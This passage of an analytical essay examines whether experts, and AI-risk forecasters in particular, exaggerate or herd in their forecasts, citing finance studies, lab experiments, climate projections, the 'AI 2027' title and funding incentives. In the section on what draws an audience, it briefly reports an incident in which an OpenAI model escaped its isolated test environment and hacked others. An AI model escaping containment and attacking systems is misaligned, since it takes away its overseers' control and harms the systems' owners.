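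The German analysts exaggerated more when more of them covered the same firm. S was 0.564 for firms with up to 20 analysts and 0.610 for firms with more than 45. This would be consistent with analysts trying to stand out, but Bernhardt and colleagues found the opposite relation in the United States, so a crowded field may not always make experts bolder. Profit forecasts for German technology shares showed exaggeration even during the dot-com bubble, when analysts were popularly believed to be following one another.

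In 2001, Zitzewitz had used a different statistical method and reached a similar conclusion about American analysts. He estimated that they exaggerated their honest differences from the consensus by a factor of about 2.4. If that factor applied to Pickering, a forecast four years below the consensus would imply an honest difference of less than two years.

Some evidence from finance, however, suggests that analysts herd. Jegadeesh and Kim (2007), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, studied recommendations to buy or sell shares rather than profit forecasts. Share prices reacted more strongly when an analyst moved away from the consensus than when one moved toward it, which suggests that investors expected analysts to herd and treated dissent as new information. Analysts may therefore exaggerate in their profit forecasts but herd in their recommendations. Concern for reputation suppresses dissent most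 easily in coarse messages, and a recommendation is closer to "yes" or "no" than to a percentage. But another study, *Do financial analysts herd?*, finds a strong incentive to herd in profit forecasts too. It relies on how the spread of forecasts changes with the number of forecasters, so it measures something different from S.

The choice of test matters just as much for exchange rates. In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, Allayioti and Garratt studied forecasts for nine currencies up to December 2024, with 40 to 50 forecasters for most of them. When they compared each forecaster's revisions with the current consensus, 86% of cases looked like herding. When they used an earlier consensus, which forecasters could have seen before revising, the figure fell to 44%. In a test based on forecast errors, 51% of cases showed neither herding nor exaggeration, and most of the rest showed exaggeration.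 Allayioti and Garratt attribute the differences between forecasters mainly to varied beliefs and noise, and stress that a forecaster can be "honest but wrong" because of a bad model.

S also can't detect a reward for one particular answer, such as the supposed reward for alarm about AI, because it cancels any bias that all forecasters share. Stock analysts do share a bias toward optimism. The German forecasts exceeded actual profits by an average of 0.77% of the share price. Marinovic and colleagues cite Hong and Kubik's finding that more optimistic analysts had more successful careers than equally accurate colleagues. They also cite evidence from mergers of brokerage houses that analysts' bias tends to be smaller where more of them compete. So in finance, competition seems to make forecasts differ more while reducing the bias they share.

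### Who deviates most

If publicity drives exaggeration, the people who profit most from publicity should exaggerate most. The economist Owen Lamont tested this on forecasts by 118 economists published in *Business Week* between 1971 and 1992. According to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996), their forecasts of economic growth moved a further 0.22 percentage points from the consensus with every ten years of experience, which is a lot when growth is often only 2 or 3%. Lamont reports in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* that these more radical forecasts were generally less accurate, so forecasters got worse as they became established.

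Age was probably not the cause, since economists who stayed with one employer changed little. The deviations did grow sharply among eleven who founded consulting firms under their own names. "When you own your own firm, you just want publicity more," Lamont told the magazine. Eleven is a small sample, and people who leave to found a firm may have been growing bolder anyway. But Mitchell and Pearce also found that independent forecasters in the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel of economists made more radical predictions than those at financial institutions.

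Lamont's result on experience did not hold up everywhere. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated his test on a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and got contradictory results, which it attributes to a difference in method between the two surveys. The Philadelphia survey does not publish forecasters' names, but that doesn't guarantee that they give their private estimates. People in the industry say that forecasters often send it the same figures they have prepared for publication, either for convenience or because they worry that the editor would notice a difference. Marinovic and colleagues also found more disagreement in this survey than in one that names its forecasters, whereas we would expect less if anonymity removed the reward for boldness.

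Naujoks and colleagues cite a study by Hong and others in which inexperienced analysts suffered more for bold or poor forecasts than experienced ones did, and stayed closer to the consensus. An AI expert who runs an independent institute or newsletter resembles Lamont's founders, while a young researcher in a large laboratory resembles Hong's junior analysts. A listener who knows nothing else about them should therefore suspect the independent expert of exaggeration more than the young researcher.

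### What people did in a laboratory

In all these studies the researchers had to guess what forecasters privately knew. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, avoided the problem by supplying the private information themselves. They had 94 participants play 64 rounds, each person acting throughout as either a reporter or an evaluator. In every round the reporter had to describe a ball with a shell and a hidden core, each either blue or orange. The ball was equally likely to come from either of two urns. In the informative urn, shell and core always matched, while in the other the two colors were unrelated.

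The reporter saw the ball's shell and sent a report. Reporters had to report a blue shell as blue but could report an orange shell as either color, and they decided which before they saw the ball. The evaluator saw the report and then the core, and estimated the chance that the ball had come from the informative urn. Evaluators earned more for accurate estimates. Reporters earned more when the estimate was higher, so they had a reason to look well informed.

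Everyone knew the share of cores that were blue, which was 60% in some rounds and 80% in others. In the 60% rounds, a reporter who saw an orange shell could infer a two-thirds chance that the core was also orange, so telling the truth was the better choice if evaluators trusted her. In the 80% rounds, the core behind an orange shell was still blue 57% of the time. A reporter who said "orange" would probably look wrong, so in theory she says "blue". This is a very simple form of herding, in which the known share of blue cores is the common prior.

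Among experienced participants, reporters chose the truthful plan less often in the 80% rounds (37% of the time) than in the 60% rounds (49%), which is the direction theory predicts. But they misreported about half the time even in the 60% rounds, where telling the truth paid slightly better given how evaluators actually behaved. About 41% of reporters mostly misreported in both kinds of round, and 30% mostly told the truth in both, although that cost them money in the 80% rounds. Only 15% switched between the two as theory predicts.

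The evaluators also surprised the experimenters by giving more weight to a blue report's accuracy when misreporting was more common. They should have given it less, because a blue report is then weaker evidence of how well informed the reporter is. In the 60% rounds, their average estimate after a blue report was 19 points higher if the core was blue than if it was orange. In the 80% rounds, where misreporting was more common, the difference was 26 points. Audiences may therefore be worst at allowing for herding in the situations where experts do it most. When the experimenters replaced the evaluators with a computer that treated every report as truthful, reporters in the 60% rounds did learn to tell the truth.

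The experiment offered no prize for standing out, so it can't show how strong exaggeration would be compared with herding. It does suggest that some people will say what they know even when it is against their interest, and that models assuming purely self-interested experts will overstate the average distortion. In Bocconi University's *Why pundits can be unreliable*, Ottaviani concludes that firms should trust experts more when the matter is more uncertain, as AI risk is. But his colleague Nunnari adds that experts have a strong incentive to be truthful when their reputation depends on how accurate they later prove. Reputation can't depend on later accuracy when the forecast is of extinction.

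### Correct calls, fame and accuracy

Denrell and Fang (2010) argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. They derived this result from a model and found support for it in two laboratory experiments and in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters. Forecasters who correctly called extreme outcomes tended to be worse overall.

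Suppose that 10 of 100 economists predict a crash every year, while the other 90 study the evidence and spot a coming crash one time in ten. When a crash comes, 19 economists have predicted it, and 10 of them would have predicted it in any year. Newspapers will interview all 19, and readers can't tell the two groups apart unless they see the economists' earlier forecasts.

Skilled forecasters can also be bold. Marinovic and colleagues cite one study of stock analysts in which bold forecasts were more accurate than those near the consensus, and another in which the boldest analysts had either the best or the worst records. An AI researcher who foresaw the success of large language models may have had real insight, or may have predicted rapid progress every year since 1990. Judging her skill requires counting her failed forecasts as well as the successful one.

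For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock gathered forecasts on politics and economics from 284 experts over about two decades and scored them against events, counting misses as well as hits. According to CEDA's *Making better economic forecasts*, he found that even the best experts were only slightly more accurate than educated lay people or simple rules, and those with a single preoccupation could do worse than dispassionate amateurs. Tetlock also found that the experts whom the media consulted most tended to be less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues. This may be a selection effect, if the media prefer confident people with one big idea, or a sincere bias, if fame makes people overconfident.

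### Famine and climate forecasts

Scientists who warn of disaster are a closer comparison for AI experts than economists who forecast growth. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by predicting that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people will starve to death". Famines killed many people in that decade, but not hundreds of millions. In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues accepted a bet from the economist Julian Simon on the prices of five metals, which Ehrlich expected to rise as resources ran short. By 1990 all five prices had fallen, adjusted for inflation, and Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07.

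In the year he lost the bet, Ehrlich received a MacArthur fellowship and a share of the Crafoord Prize, one of the highest honors in ecology. The awards show that a very public error need not do much harm to a scientist's reputation, which weakens one of the restraints on exaggeration. Ehrlich had done respected research on other subjects, so the awards are not evidence that science rewards false alarms. His readiness to bet suggests that he believed his forecasts, so if rewards distorted them at all, they probably did so by influencing what he believed. The bet was also a poor test of his views. It concerned metals rather than food, and economists who later reran it over other ten-year periods since 1900 found that Ehrlich would have won in most of them.

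Climate scientists may instead have understated the danger. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013) that scientists lean toward the less alarming estimate because their profession values restraint and distrusts emotion, so overstating a danger looks less professional than understating it. One of their main examples was sea level, which had risen faster than projected. The 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, left possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow out of its numerical range for sea level rise because scientists could not yet model them well.

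Later checks support this only in part. Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with what happened. Ten matched the observations, and 14 did after adjustment for differences between assumed and actual emissions and other influences on the climate. That makes a general bias toward understatement unlikely. Törnqvist and colleagues (2025) found that the IPCC's mid-1990s projection of sea level rise was close, at about 8 centimeters over 30 years compared with an actual 9, although it underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets. The IPCC has also overstated a risk, writing in its 2007 report that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, a claim it later withdrew.

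Some of the low estimates may also come from scientists who left out a process that nobody can model because they were following a sensible rule about evidence, not because they feared looking alarmist. A number that omits a poorly understood danger is still too low as a best estimate of the total. Anonymity would not correct this, since the scientists would apply the same rule in private.

Ehrlich wrote a popular book in his own name, while the IPCC's authors had to agree on every estimate and defend it to reviewers. That probably explains their different records better than their subjects do. It suggests that exaggeration is more likely in an AI researcher's book or viral post than in a large committee's report, which is more likely to leave something out than to exaggerate.

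### Testing forecasts about AI

The tests used on profit forecasts can also be used on forecasts that an AI system will reach a specific milestone by a specific date. The tester needs each forecast, the consensus on the day the expert made it, and the date the milestone arrived. Testers can't detect herding from a single milestone. If it arrives before the consensus date, everyone who forecast a later date than the consensus was too late, so S can't fall below 0.5 even if every expert was herding. Across many milestones this problem averages out. Even then, it would take about 140 independent forecasts to distinguish a bias as large as the German analysts' from chance, and experts who follow the same few laboratories don't make independent forecasts.

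The test also has to include milestones that AI has not yet reached. Milestones already reached are disproportionately ones that came early, so counting only those would make cautious experts look worse than they are. And because S cancels out any bias that all the experts share, it can't show whether rewards push the whole field toward alarm. Testing for that would mean checking whether forecast dates were too early on average, across enough milestones that one unexpected breakthrough or delay would not determine the result.

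A probability of extinction can't be checked this way, because there is no series of past outcomes to compare it with. An expert's record on milestones is some evidence of how well she judges the technology, but weaker evidence of whether she exaggerates the danger. She may give honest dates for milestones because people will check them, and still inflate or play down the probability of extinction.

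## The attention and status a warning earns

Critics of AI alarm often assume that alarm is rewarded. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, in *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* (Techdirt, 2023), accused the best-known doomsayers of "Panic-as-a-Business" and argued that irrational fears sell. If she is right, experts are rewarded for alarm in particular, which could push a whole field's risk estimates upward. Psychologists and media researchers have measured parts of this reward, mostly on subjects far from AI.

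### Whether mentioning danger makes a speaker look competent

Boyer and Parren (2015), in *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence*, asked Americans to compare two descriptions of the same product that differed in substance by one sentence. For example, one account of a guided trek in the Amazon mentioned leeches that can cause deep burns, while the other mentioned colorful birds and flowers. Of the 111 people who took long enough to have read the texts, 73% thought the author who mentioned leeches was more competent, and 22% chose the other author. The gap was similar for instructions on installing a computer program (69% to 26%) but much smaller for a stew recipe (56% to 41%), where the only danger was that the meat might turn bitter.

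Boyer and Parren compared these shares with one-third, the share expected if people chose at random among the three answers. Hardly anybody chose the third answer, "don't know", so one-half is a fairer benchmark, and by that standard the recipe result could be chance. But in a second study, where the rival description contained bad news that wasn't dangerous, such as the region's poverty, between 60% and 73% of readers still preferred the author who mentioned a danger. A gloomy tone alone therefore doesn't explain the result.

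The advantage depends on readers being able to compare the author with someone who gives no warning. When 69 people read the descriptions one at a time, they rated the first one they saw about equally useful whether it mentioned a danger (5.4 out of 7) or not (5.5). In a final study, readers again thought the author who mentioned a danger more competent, but also less pleasant, and overall no more honest. An AI researcher might therefore look more expert on a panel beside a colleague who mentions no dangers, but gain nothing from the same remarks when interviewed alone. The hazards in these studies were small and believable. Boyer and Parren guess that the effect could be at least as strong for serious threats, if people believe in them. They also suggest that people seldom test a warning, so someone who gives a false one may keep the credit for it.

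Harsh critics get a similar benefit. In 1983 the psychologist Teresa Amabile edited book reviews from *The New York Times* into favorable and unfavorable versions. According to The Dish's *(How does one describe being good at sucking at something?)* (2014), she showed them to 55 students, who thought the unfavorable reviewer smarter "by a lot", though also less warm. The abstract in Bakadesuyo's *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent* adds that this happened even when independent judges thought the favorable review was better. People may respond to this incentive without planning to. Progress Focused's *The cruelty incentive* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which participants became more critical when they believed their audience had higher status than they did.

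Researchers can be harsh critics whether they attack a company's safety plan or ridicule predictions of doom. Amabile's result therefore gives both sides a reason to be harsh and doesn't favor alarm in particular.

Audiences also value reliability. When psychologists asked 4,786 people to compare a scientist whose results are boring but certain with one whose results are exciting but uncertain, respondents thought the first was smarter and the better scientist. Pickering could lose esteem by giving a dramatic estimate if her listeners notice how little evidence supports it. US adults in the panel behind *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* already viewed AI scientists less favorably than climate scientists or scientists in general between 2023 and 2025, mainly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. An AI scientist who warns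 about such consequences might win back some trust or confirm the suspicion.

### What draws an audience

The best evidence on attention comes from Upworthy, a website that tested several headlines for each story by showing them to visitors at random. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analyzed 12,448 of these tests, which covered about 54,000 headlines and 2.8 million clicks. Each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

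These percentages are relative to a low click rate. On average, 1.39% of the people who saw a headline clicked on it, so one more negative word would raise that to about 1.42%, or roughly 320 extra readers per million. Other features of a headline can matter much more. In one test, two headlines for the same story had click rates of 0.92% and 0.21%.

Robertson and colleagues also found that words associated with fear slightly reduced clicks, though they had expected an increase. Sad words increased clicks, and angry words had no clear effect. An expert who wants readers may therefore do better with a sad story than a frightening one. Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear might matter more when people share an article, because sharing is more public than clicking. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* supports the idea that people share bad news more, but bad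 news need not be frightening.

Warnings of extinction did badly when researchers tested messages about AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) gave 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each. They wanted to find out which of 18 messages, on six themes, would move people to act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and even among people aged 18 to 24 it came only fourth. Public searches for "AI extinction" had also stayed extremely low despite years of prominent warnings.

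Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilize the public, so they measured willingness to act rather than curiosity. People might watch an hour of video about extinction but then sign a petition about jobs. Still, if experts chose their message purely to mobilize the general public, most would talk about unemployment.

The polling firm Engagious met similar resistance in the summer of 2026, when it tested scripts on groups of liberals and conservatives who turned a dial as they listened. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the warnings with a real incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped its isolated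 test environment and hacked others. Participants then found catastrophic risk much more plausible, and many were horrified. They responded more to the incident than to the standing of the people giving the warnings, but the firm also changed other parts of the script and had no control group, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

A more receptive audience came to a talk at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that among 89 attendees, the median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe rose from 50% before the talk to 70% after it. These people had chosen to attend, and most were already worried. An expert can build a career on an audience like this even if the average voter is unmoved.

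Online video can reach such people cheaply. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Chen and Abramovitch estimated that good channels about AI safety produce 150 to 300 "quality-adjusted" minutes of viewing per dollar spent, while a dollar of YouTube advertising buys about 8 ordinary minutes. They adjusted for quality by multiplying viewing time by their own scores for the audience, the clarity of the message and their agreement with it. The difference is smaller without this adjustment. Robert Miles, the first AI safety YouTuber most people named, had about 31.6 million viewer-minutes for an estimated $1 million, or 32 minutes per dollar. Chen and Abramovitch then counted each member of his audience as worth 12 average people.

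The raw data are shaky too. One video maker protested that they undercounted his short videos, and that his score should be 389 instead of 18. He also pointed out that they listed 17 million views for a podcast that had about 1 million. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* nevertheless advertises "attention arbitrage" at about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* objects that viewing time is the wrong measure if the goal is to make people act. Viewing time is a reasonable measure of attention, but showing that alarm attracts more of it would require comparing these channels with equally well-made ones that are cheerful about AI.

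### A reward for the subject or for the number

Pickering could attract a large audience by talking about catastrophe without exaggerating at all. Suppose that a warning brings her T views whatever probability she gives, plus k views for every unit of log odds by which she exaggerates. Suppose also that exaggerating by d units costs her the equivalent of q × d² views, because it makes her uneasy and someone might expose her. Her net reward is

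T + k × d − q × d²

and it is largest when d = k/(2q). T has dropped out, so the popularity of the subject has no effect on how much she exaggerates. If she believes 30%, k is 20,000 and q is 50,000, she exaggerates by 0.2 and says 34%. She would say 34% whether T was a million views or ten million.

The attention and status a warning earns affect who speaks. If warnings attract more attention than reassurance, researchers who are sincerely worried will give more interviews than those who aren't, and the public will hear from a disproportionate number of worried researchers. These rewards can also encourage exaggeration if the audience has a threshold. If reporters call only researchers who put the risk at 25% or more, someone who believes it is 20% would lose that entire audience by saying so.

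Most of the evidence on attention concerns T. The video figures show that the subject has an audience, and Boyer and Parren compared a danger with no danger rather than with a smaller one. The Upworthy tests come closest to measuring k because each test compared headlines for the same story, and the gain from darker wording was small. The reach of individual warnings also varies for reasons that have little to do with how alarming they are, as it did for Coxon's and Leike's resignation posts. A direct test would show readers the same interview with an AI researcher, who estimates the risk at 10% in some copies and 50% in others, then ask how competent the researcher seemed and whether they wanted to read more.

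### The title "AI 2027"

In April 2025 a small group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpass people. It became one of the most widely read forecasts in the field. Its authors' median dates (the dates they thought equally likely to be too early or too late) were later than 2027, so the title looks like a clear exaggeration to get attention.

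The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of 2027 when the project began in the summer of 2024, but it had moved to 2028 by publication. His co-author Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction, the year he thought most likely, "and because it would be annoying to change". Alexander put the other authors' medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a one-in-five chance of events moving that fast or faster. A footnote on the scenario's front page also disclosed the later medians.

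A forecaster's most likely year can easily be earlier than the median. Suppose someone gives a 15% chance to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027 itself, 17% to 2028, and spreads the remaining 48% thinly over all later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in late 2028, and there is a 65% chance that 2027 will end without the event. This person can honestly name 2027 as the most likely year, but many readers will think they mean the event will probably happen then. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, another co-author, recalled that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as "one of the most likely years, or close to the modal year".

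The team behind AI 2027 chose its title with an internal survey. Kokotajlo liked "What 2027 Looks Like", because the project grew out of "What 2026 Looks Like", a forecast he wrote in 2021 that had held up well. One member later thought another candidate, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better. Yudkowsky complained afterward that the team had sacrificed its credibility in 2027 for short-term gains. A member replied that the team would probably have changed the title if he had objected before the launch. The team's own explanation for keeping the date was that changing it in a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. The motive a critic would suspect came from a reader, who defended the title on the grounds that no alternative would have attracted as much attention.

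If the title "AI 2027" gives Kokotajlo's most likely year, incentives did not distort it. If readers take it for a median, it is about a year too early for him and about four years too early for Lifland, whose median was 2031. The scenario was supposed to represent Kokotajlo's view rather than a compromise, though Lifland later thought he could reasonably have pushed for a date between their two estimates. Wanting attention may still have influenced which true statement the authors chose for the title. Anyone checking only for false statements would miss this influence, and the authors may not have noticed it either.

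Kokotajlo and Lifland have both since published later dates. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's, and Lifland's appear with his reasons in the discussion below it. The definition of the milestone varies, so small differences between dates mean little.

| | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| During 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
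| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |

By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median was December 2030. People who cared only about alarming the public would have had little reason to publish these revisions, so the revisions count in favor of the authors' sincerity. They are weaker evidence about whether the title was chosen to attract attention, because putting a later date in a blog post loses much less attention than putting it on the cover, and many people who remember "2027" will never see the update.

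### Where high estimates are normal

A figure that sounds extreme to the public may be ordinary among the people whose opinion the speaker values most. Suppose Pickering privately believes 30% but, to fit in, moves her stated estimate a third of the way in log odds toward that of the people around her. She then says 21% among colleagues who say 10%, and 39% among friends who say 60%. A newspaper reader who knows only that most researchers say about 10% would think she said 39% to get attention by disagreeing, when she was conforming to her friends. Before the Harvard talk began, the median estimate in the room was already 50%, so a speaker who wanted to please that audience had no reason to lower a high estimate.

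The forecaster Nuño Sempere made a related criticism from inside the effective altruism movement, which has supported much of the work on AI risk. In a 2023 essay, *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, he explained his unease about very high estimates, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. He suspected that his community was better at finding and spreading arguments for danger than arguments against it. He also distrusted long chains of reasoning built on imprecise concepts, and thought the community had problems with how it formed its beliefs. People who hear mostly one side's best arguments can become sincerely biased without anyone lying.

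One reply is that people who think about AI risk for a living may be more worried because they understand it better. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey of AI experts in which those least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This could be because the arguments are good and persuade people who study them. It could also be because only people who are already worried study the arguments, or because those who study them absorb one another's opinions. Sempere's criticism also applies to sceptics, since a researcher whose colleagues all dismiss the danger may never hear the best case for it.

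To separate persuasion from conformity, someone would need to record newcomers' impressions before they learn what the group thinks, then give some of them the arguments without the group's estimates. A survey before and after a public talk can't separate the two, because the audience hears the arguments and the speakers' opinions together.

The dates in the table show how hard it is to tell conformity from a response to new evidence. In the months before *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo's median moved later and Lifland's moved earlier, narrowing the gap between them from five years to three. Close colleagues who wanted to agree would behave like this, but both men also attributed their changes partly to the same forecasting model, which was new evidence for each of them. Lifland put his date later than the model's because he thought the model might be wrong. By November the gap was five years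 again, which is hard to explain if the main pressure was to conform.

This community also rewards some kinds of dissent. When the pseudonymous critic titotal published a long attack on the model behind *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledged several mistakes and paid a $500 bounty, but rejected the broader conclusions. Lifland cited corrections to the model among his reasons for moving his median to 2033 that July. Titotal's attack was on the dates, so it is less clear how the community would treat a member who came to think the danger itself was small.

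## Grants, investment and company interest in warnings

A warning about AI can bring in money as well as attention. Foundations pay people to study the danger, and investors back people who seem to know that powerful AI is coming soon. AI companies may win customers or shut out competitors if the public thinks their technology is dangerous. These incentives reward different claims, though critics often treat them as a single motive. Grants favor claims that catastrophe is likely, while investment favors claims that powerful AI will arrive soon and may even favor claims that catastrophe is unlikely. AI companies benefit from only some kinds of warning, and others would hurt their business.

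### Grants for studying extinction

Thomas Dietterich, a prominent machine-learning researcher, objected in 2023 that groups studying extinction risk get their funding because of that risk. Suppose Joan Pickering runs a small institute on such grants. If she came to believe that the chance of catastrophe was 0.1% instead of 10%, she could lose the institute by saying so. She has much less to gain from raising her estimate from 10% to 20%, because if a foundation averages the estimates of twenty experts, the average would rise by only half a percentage point. So grants probably give experts more reason to avoid lowering their estimates than to raise them.

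For years, the largest funder of this work has been Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is another major donor. Moskovitz and Tallinn also invested in Anthropic in 2021, so they stand to profit from the growth of AI while paying for warnings about it. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) defends the people who warn but concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to spread the message, and that any powerful interest group deserves skepticism. He adds that industry insiders are promoting much of the criticism of these groups for their own reasons.

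A common reply is that the same people could earn far more by building AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, while its competitors offer top engineers eight or nine figures. He imagines an outside evaluator who has the same skills as an Anthropic employee but earns a fifth of the pay. At the entry level, she would earn $80,000 and give up $3.2 million over ten years. Someone who accepts that loss is probably not exaggerating the risk for the salary.

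This reply holds only for people the companies would hire. A skilled engineer at a nonprofit has almost certainly turned down a lot of money, but for a philosopher or a campaigner the grant may be the best-paid work available. The reply also assumes that the evaluator will stay in her current job. Karpf expects her to apply to Anthropic eventually, which would give her a reason not to offend the company. Low pay can therefore make an expert reluctant to criticize a particular company's models even while grants reward her for general alarm. Karpf also cites the blogger SE Gyges, who argues that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

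Rewards can also change what people believe. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the deep-learning team Google Brain, describes how this might happen in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. He has seen people start with mild statements about the dangers of AI, receive praise or other rewards, and become more alarmist over time. They felt obliged to stay consistent with the position they had taken publicly. Giving up a large salary might strengthen this effect, since the sacrifice is easier to justify if the danger is real. But Ng adds that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and that he prefers to argue about the merits of policies.

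Grant-funded researchers could also have high estimates because of a selection effect, since worried people look for this kind of work. In that case, the researchers should have been just as worried before their first grant. If grants distort their statements, their estimates should rise after the money arrives, or fall less than other experts' estimates when reassuring evidence appears. Checking this would require dated statements from before and after the grant, not just a list of who funds whom.

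### Money for saying that AI will arrive soon

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published an essay titled *The AI Timelines Scam*. It argues that several pressures bias "timelines", or forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, toward early dates. The simplest of these pressures is money. An investor who wants a return of 20% a year will pay about 1.7 times as much for a payoff in 13 years as for the same payoff in 16. Someone seeking investment who expects a profitable milestone in 16 years can attract considerably more by saying 13. Donors have a similar reason to prefer a problem that looks urgent.

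Taylor pointed to a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected very advanced AI within ten years. She also thought researchers' attacks on Gary Marcus, already a critic of the field's methods, systematically favored early dates. Her evidence about Marcus was weak. One of the researchers she quoted replied that she had taken him out of context and that he was more skeptical than Marcus about such AI arriving soon. Another reader said people were annoyed with Marcus for claiming credit for ideas that many in the field already held.

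Scott Alexander was among the first to object. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic about how soon AI would arrive, but said that most of the people he knew who expected AI soon worked at nonprofits, and that many of those she criticized were professors. Another participant replied that nonprofits and academics have even more reason than businesses to call a new technology extremely dangerous, because they sell advice, which is worth more when a technology brings great opportunities and great risks. This is a plausible motive for exaggerating the danger, but less clearly one for exaggerating how soon AI will arrive, since experts can also sell advice about a danger thirty years away.

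Alexander mainly objected that Taylor had listed only the biases on one side. He thought she could have written an equally compelling essay about a bias toward late dates. If a critic can tell such a story whether or not the bias exists, hearing it should not change anyone's mind. Taylor replied that she could not have written the opposite essay without lying, and that courts don't refuse to hear one side just because the other could also present a case.

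Another participant gave part of the opposite case. Late dates were then the dominant view among AI researchers, who considered them more scientifically respectable. Many feared that the field would lose credibility and funding if the hype collapsed, especially those who remembered the "AI winters", periods when funding fell sharply after earlier promises failed. An early date can therefore raise money now but reduce the field's funding later. The person who makes the promise may get most of the benefit, while the whole field shares the loss.

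Alexander was right that listing pressures does not measure them. He suggested asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying. Their answers would at least show which views they think their colleagues punish. Taylor's critics did not measure the pressures either, so the exchange gives good reasons to expect distortion in both directions but no way to tell which is larger.

The discussion also raised two ways an honest expert's public statements can mislead people about when she expects AI. If AI arrives soon, there will be less time to prepare and fewer people will have worked on the problem, so each hour of work on that possibility may do more good. Pickering might think there is only a 20% chance of AI within five years and still spend most of her time, and most of her interviews, on it. Listeners would then assume that she expects AI within five years. They can also think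 she expects AI later than she does, if she has a technical reason to expect it soon but keeps that reason quiet to avoid helping anyone build it. One participant suggested that such a researcher could publish her dates and say roughly what share of her reasons she was withholding.

In 2025, a participant in the discussion who had expected a crash after the hype wrote that they had been "way too bearish" about AI's practical and economic impact. The people promoting AI, whatever their incentives, had been right that it was underrated. A listener who dismissed them because of those incentives would have been further from the truth, although money may still have influenced what they said in 2019.

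Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is the clearest recent case of someone attracting money by predicting that AI would advance soon. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay arguing that artificial general intelligence could arrive within years. By July he had raised $225 million for an investment fund with the same name, according to *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026). The money came from Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and from the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Aschenbrenner had never managed money before, so his investors were probably paying largely for the essay's view of the future.

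He bet on companies that supply the AI industry with data centers, memory chips and power. Son reports that the fund's assets peaked at $45 billion in July 2026, though other reports put the peak at just over $20 billion. The larger figure may include borrowed money, since the fund reportedly had about four-to-one leverage. When the shares fell that month, lenders demanded more collateral, and the fund had to sell its publicly traded holdings to the investment firm Citadel at a discount. That left it with about $10 billion. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* put its assets at more than $10 billion in November 2026, mostly in private companies, including an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic.

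Aschenbrenner's willingness to bet so heavily suggests that he believed his forecast, although fund managers who bet with other people's money usually share more in the gains than in the losses. The crash is weak evidence about whether the forecast was right. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, blames the borrowing and the lack of diversification instead. The fund opened within weeks of the essay, so he may have had the fund in mind while writing, but nobody has shown that. He has a much clearer financial interest in anything he has said since, because the fund's holdings gain value when other investors adopt his view.

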